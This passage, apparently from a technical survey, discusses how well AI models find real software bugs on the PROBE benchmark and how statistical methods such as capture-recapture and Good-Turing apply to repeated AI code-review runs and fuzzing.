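| GPT-5.6 Terra, medium | 9.1% | 7.6% | 3,093 | $224 | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 7.9% | 5.8% | 3,472 | $421 | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 7.6% | 7.0% | 2,774 | $15 | 89% |

The tenth model, Claude Opus 5, was run on only five of the projects to save money. It found 21.2% of their bugs, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort (20.9%) and more than twice as many as Claude Sonnet 5 (9.5%).

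Recall depended mostly on how many bugs a model reported (correlation 0.94). Precision varied little between models, so those with higher recall mostly reported more bugs of every sort and were no better at picking out the ones that maintainers fixed.

Recall also varied a lot between projects, averaging about 3% on sqlglot, a tool that translates between database languages, and over 40% on liquidjs, which fills in web page templates. Sqlglot has 512 of the 2,457 reference bugs, so it lowers overall recall considerably. Without it, the best run's recall would be about 24%.

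### Real bugs that maintainers did not fix

The panel judged 85% of the sampled reports to be real bugs, although few matched anything the maintainers fixed. Two models judged each report first, and if they disagreed, two others decided. All were told to demonstrate the bug with input a real user might supply.

The 85% may be too high. One of the researchers graded 180 of the reports without seeing the panel's verdicts, and confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43. The panel had confirmed 147 of the same 180. It confirmed nine reports that the researcher rejected, and rejected none that the researcher confirmed.

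The models and the maintainers also tended to find different kinds of bug. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the models' reports but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures on values such as zero or an empty list made up 14% of the reports and 9% of the fixes. Maintainers more often added support for inputs that the program should have handled, added missing features that the documentation promised, and corrected wrong type declarations. Paina and colleagues suggest that people notice when a program visibly fails or does not do what its documentation says, while models notice faulty logic in the code.

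The scaffold's instructions probably contribute to this difference. They tell the model to spend its time reading code rather than building test cases, although it may run short scripts. About 84% of the bugs the models reported need only a particular input to appear, compared with 74% of those maintainers fixed. The other bugs often need a particular platform, unlucky timing or a person looking at the screen. A system that used each program as its users do might find more of them.

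Maintainers will fix some of the unmatched bugs later. To estimate how many, the researchers fitted three curves to the timing of the fixes. The curves imply that maintainers will have fixed between about 5,200 and 9,400 of the original bugs after five to ten years. A tool that reported exactly those bugs would have a precision of only 26% to 47% against the current list. Even so, most of the real bugs that the models reported would still be unfixed after ten years if maintainers kept working at the same pace.

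The total is very uncertain. Extended indefinitely, the same curves predict that maintainers would eventually fix 13,030, 15,089 or 747,859 bugs, depending on the curve. All three fit the 18 months of data fairly well, but they predict very different numbers of slow fixes after that. None of these totals includes bugs that nobody would ever fix.

### What repeated runs add

A model that reviews the same code twice reports some different bugs the second time. In PROBE, a second run of Muse Spark repeated on average 63% of the first run's findings, and a second run of GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort repeated 57%.

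The five Muse Spark runs together found 26.7% of the reference bugs and cost about $820 at list prices. The single GPT-5.6 Sol run cost more and found 20.8%. But the Muse Spark runs also produced 15,233 distinct findings to check, compared with 8,285 reports from the Sol run.

Repeated runs can also help filter findings. Of the findings that appeared in all ten Luna runs, 10.5% matched a maintainer's fix, compared with 7.0% of those from a single run. In the JavaScript test by Tal and colleagues, findings that matched the reference set were also much more likely than others to recur.

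Paina and colleagues describe the repeated runs with a statistical model called a stable-beta process. Each possible finding has its own chance of appearing in a run. A core of findings has a high chance and keeps coming back, and an endless supply of others has a very low chance. Three numbers set the shape: α is the average number of findings per run, c affects how much the runs overlap, and σ affects how fast rare findings accumulate. From run r to run r + 1, the expected number of new findings changes like this:

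new in run r + 1 = new in run r × (r − 1 + c + σ)/(r + c).

For Luna, α is 2,644, c is 0.254 and σ is 0.287. By this formula, the second run adds about 1,140 findings, the tenth adds about 295, and an eleventh would still add about 275. The formula gives a total of about 5,680 findings after five runs, and the actual total was 5,689.

The researchers also tried a simpler model, in which every finding in a finite pool is equally likely to appear. The data clearly ruled it out. For Luna, the model estimated a pool of 7,577 findings, only 105 more than the 7,472 that had already appeared, but the later runs were still adding hundreds of new findings each.

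Ten runs cannot prove that the supply of findings is endless, but if a long tail brings the number of distinct findings above the number of real bugs, some findings must be false. With U real bugs and K distinct findings, the false share is at least 1 − U/K. For example, if PROBE's projects had 10,000 real bugs in total, at least 34% of Muse Spark's 15,233 findings would be false.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with GPT-5 mini. Each run reported between 125 and 147 suspicious places, and the ten runs together reported 243 different ones. Of these, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

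They also gave the same 8,115 candidates to other models. The ten GPT-5 mini runs had already found 97% to 99% of what the stronger models reported, and no other model added more than four findings. Changing the model therefore added very few findings when the scaffold had already selected the places to examine. The researchers did not test these findings by running the code, so some may be false.

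### Estimating the total from two searches

The overlap between repeated searches can help estimate how many flaws they missed. *Probabilities in Proofreading* (Polya, 1976) gives the example of two people who proofread the same text separately. One finds 30 misprints and the other finds 24, with 20 in common. The second reader therefore found two thirds of the first reader's 30. If the second reader's 24 are also two thirds of all the misprints, there are 36 in total. Together the two readers found 34, so two probably remain.

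In general, if two searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws and m of these are the same,

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Biologists call this method *capture–recapture*. They catch some animals, mark them, release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked. The formula assumes that what one search finds does not depend on what the other finds, which Polya calls essential. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) gives a theorem for the estimate.

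Software engineers have used the method for decades. In 1973, Basin proposed comparing the errors that two testers find, which makes planting errors unnecessary. Eick and colleagues later applied the idea to people inspecting software designs.

Briand and colleagues tested capture–recapture on documents that describe what a program should do. They used data from experiments in which NASA professionals inspected eight document versions, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight people read each version separately. The researchers formed every possible smaller team from these readers, applied several variants of the method to each team's findings, and compared the estimates with the true number of defects.

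The estimates were usually too low, and no version was accurate enough to be useful with fewer than four inspectors. The researchers recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others, but with three inspectors its estimates were still typically 27% too low. Other versions came closer on average but occasionally gave several times the true number.

### Why the estimate is too low

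The main problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Take a program with 100 flaws, of which 50 have an 80% chance of turning up in any search and 50 have a 10% chance. On average:

- Each search finds 40 easy flaws and 5 hard ones, 45 in total.
- Both searches find the same 32 easy flaws and 0.5 hard ones, so m is 32.5.
- The estimated total is 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62.

Together the two searches have found about 57 flaws, so the estimate is that about five remain, when over 40 actually remain. The searches overlap so much because both find the easy flaws, but in the formula a large overlap implies that almost all the flaws have been found.

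If neither search could find any of the hard flaws, each would find 40 flaws, with 32 in common, and the estimate would be exactly 50. In this extreme case of a shared blind spot, the estimate leaves out the hard flaws, because flaws that neither search can find don't affect any of the numbers in the formula.

*The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading* (Tierney, 1983) shows how far too low an estimate of the errors left after several readings can be if it assumes that all errors are equally easy to notice. If a reader has a 90% chance of noticing each error on each reading, four readings leave an average of one error in 10,000. If the chance averages 90% but differs between errors, many more can remain. In one of Tierney's examples, the true number remaining is 22 times the estimate. Tierney warns that the same problem may affect models of program debugging.

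### Applying the formula to AI reviews

The formula requires the number of findings that two particular runs share. PROBE's figures, 63% for Muse Spark and 57% for Luna, are for pairs of runs. They match the fitted model in the paper's appendix, where two runs share a fraction (1 − σ)/(1 + c) of their findings. The share of findings that at least one of the other runs repeated would be larger.

The two-run estimates in this table come from dividing the average number of findings per run, after merging duplicates, by the share of findings that a second run repeated. Neither Paina and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues made these estimates.

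| | Findings per run | Share repeated by a second run | Estimated total from two runs | Distinct findings actually made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 on PROBE | 7,770 | 63% | About 12,300 | 15,233 in five runs |
| GPT-5.6 Luna on PROBE | 2,636 | 57% | About 4,600 | 7,472 in ten runs |
| GPT-5 mini on Pillow | 134 | 79% | About 170 | 243 in ten runs |

In every row, the estimated total is smaller than the number of findings the same model went on to make. A user who stopped after two Luna runs would have estimated a total of about 4,600 findings, but the next eight runs took the count past that. These totals include false findings, so they don't estimate the number of real bugs.

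PROBE's reference bugs allow a stricter test, because their true number is known. One Muse Spark run found 391 of them on average, and five runs together found about 656. Suppose there are N bugs and each has the same chance p of turning up in a run. Then

N × p = 391 and N × (1 − (1 − p)⁵) = 656.

The solution is p ≈ 0.59 and N ≈ 664. By this estimate, the five runs found 99% of the bugs, but in fact they found 27%. Errors in the reference set could explain only a small part of this gap.

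### The chance that the next finding is new

A related method, the Good–Turing estimate, doesn't try to count everything. It estimates the chance that the next thing found will be new:

chance that the next find is new ≈ finds seen exactly once / all finds so far, including repeats.

If a birdwatcher has recorded 200 birds and only two belong to species seen just once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 1%. If 80 do, the chance is about 40%, and many species are still unseen.

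*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this to fuzzing, treating each test input as an animal and each path through the program as a species. In one example, a fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs on the image library libjpeg-turbo in 12 hours, and 447 paths occurred exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447/63.6 million, or 7 in a million. At the fuzzer's speed, this meant a new path roughly every minute and a half. After 24 hours, the estimate was one roughly every 15 minutes.

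The fuzzer had not crashed the program. A crash would count as a new kind of result, so the same figure is an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this as a way to measure the remaining risk when testing has found no errors. However, this is the chance for a single input, and a fuzzer tries millions of inputs a day.

Böhme also estimated the total number of paths with a formula by the statistician Anne Chao. If S is the number found so far, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, then

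estimated total ≈ S + f₁²/(2f₂).

After 12 hours, this gave 4,944 + 447²/(2 × 70), or about 6,400 paths. After 24 hours it gave roughly 5,200. By the end of a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, and the estimate was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was about 18% above the final one, and the 24-hour estimate was below the number of paths the fuzzer later found. Such errors may arise because a fuzzer uses what it has already found to choose its next inputs, while the formulas assume that it always samples in the same way. Böhme tested the methods on six programs and found them reasonably accurate despite this. Researchers are still working out how far to trust such estimates, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes ways to test them.

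Böhme's estimates cover only what the fuzzer can reach with its starting files and its ways of changing them. The same limit is severe in the Pillow scans. The ten runs made 1,343 reports, including repeats, and 55 places were reported only once. By the Good–Turing formula, the chance that the next report would be new was about 4%, so an eleventh run should have added only five or six places. Wu and colleagues used a version of Chao's formula to estimate that their system could report about 302 places in total, of which the ten runs had found 80%.

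But people later found and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow, and the ten runs together had reported only four of them (19%). For 14 of the 21, the system never listed the faulty place as a candidate. In eight of these cases, it had no rule for that kind of flaw. An automatic filter removed two more before the model saw them. The model therefore saw only five, and it reported four of them. Wu and colleagues note that the estimate of 302 covers only what their rules can reach. More runs would not have found the 16 vulnerabilities that the model never saw.

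### Which assumptions fail for similar AI reviewers

Good–Turing's main assumption is that the next search works like the earlier ones. Repeated runs of one model with the same prompt satisfy this better than a fuzzer does, because a later run doesn't use the results of earlier ones. The estimate can therefore predict quite well what another identical run would add, but not what a different prompt, scaffold or person would find. It also fails if the scaffold directs later runs to neglected code, as Cloudflare's does.

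The findings within one run are not independent either. In the Pillow scans, the model judged candidates in small batches, and when its verdict on one changed between runs, its verdicts on others in the same batch often changed too. A run with 134 findings therefore gives less information than 134 independent judgements would.

Capture–recapture needs the stronger assumption that all flaws are about equally easy to find. One remedy is to sort the flaws into groups of similar difficulty and make an estimate for each. *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods* (Vander Wiel and Votta, 1993) found in simulations that this worked well with a small number of uniform groups. For AI reviews, sorting by kind of bug is probably not enough, because bugs of the same kind can evidently still differ greatly in how easily a model notices them. Even within one kind, PROBE's Luna runs typically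 overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes.

Using a different model for the second search doesn't seem to provide the independence that the formula needs. Other models found a reference bug 87% of the time when all nine Luna runs found it, but only 5% of the time when none of the nine did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that when two models both answer a test question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among accurate models. Two of the models, from different companies, chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong. This is only indirect evidence about code review, because choosing the same wrong answer is different from missing the same bug.

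False findings can instead make the estimate too high. Suppose two reviewers each find 40 of a program's 80 flaws, with 20 in common. The estimate is then 40 × 40 / 20 = 80, which is correct. If each also reports 20 false flaws that the other does not, the estimate becomes 60 × 60 / 20 = 180. An estimate of real flaws should therefore use only findings that have passed a reliable check. Scoring two reports of the same bug as different bugs also makes the estimate too high, because m is then too small.

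The formula can also combine a model's search with the maintainers', which are much less alike than two runs of one model. GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort reported 6,675 bugs, of which about 6,300 would be real if the panel's 95% is right. It found 415 of the maintainers' 2,457. This gives 2,457 × 6,300 / 415, or roughly 37,000 real bugs in the 20 projects. Paina and colleagues make no such estimate, and there are good reasons to distrust it. Briand and colleagues note that inspectors who specialise in different kinds of defect find fewer in common, which makes the estimate too high, and the models and maintainers did tend to find different kinds. Bugs that are hard for both to find would make it too low.
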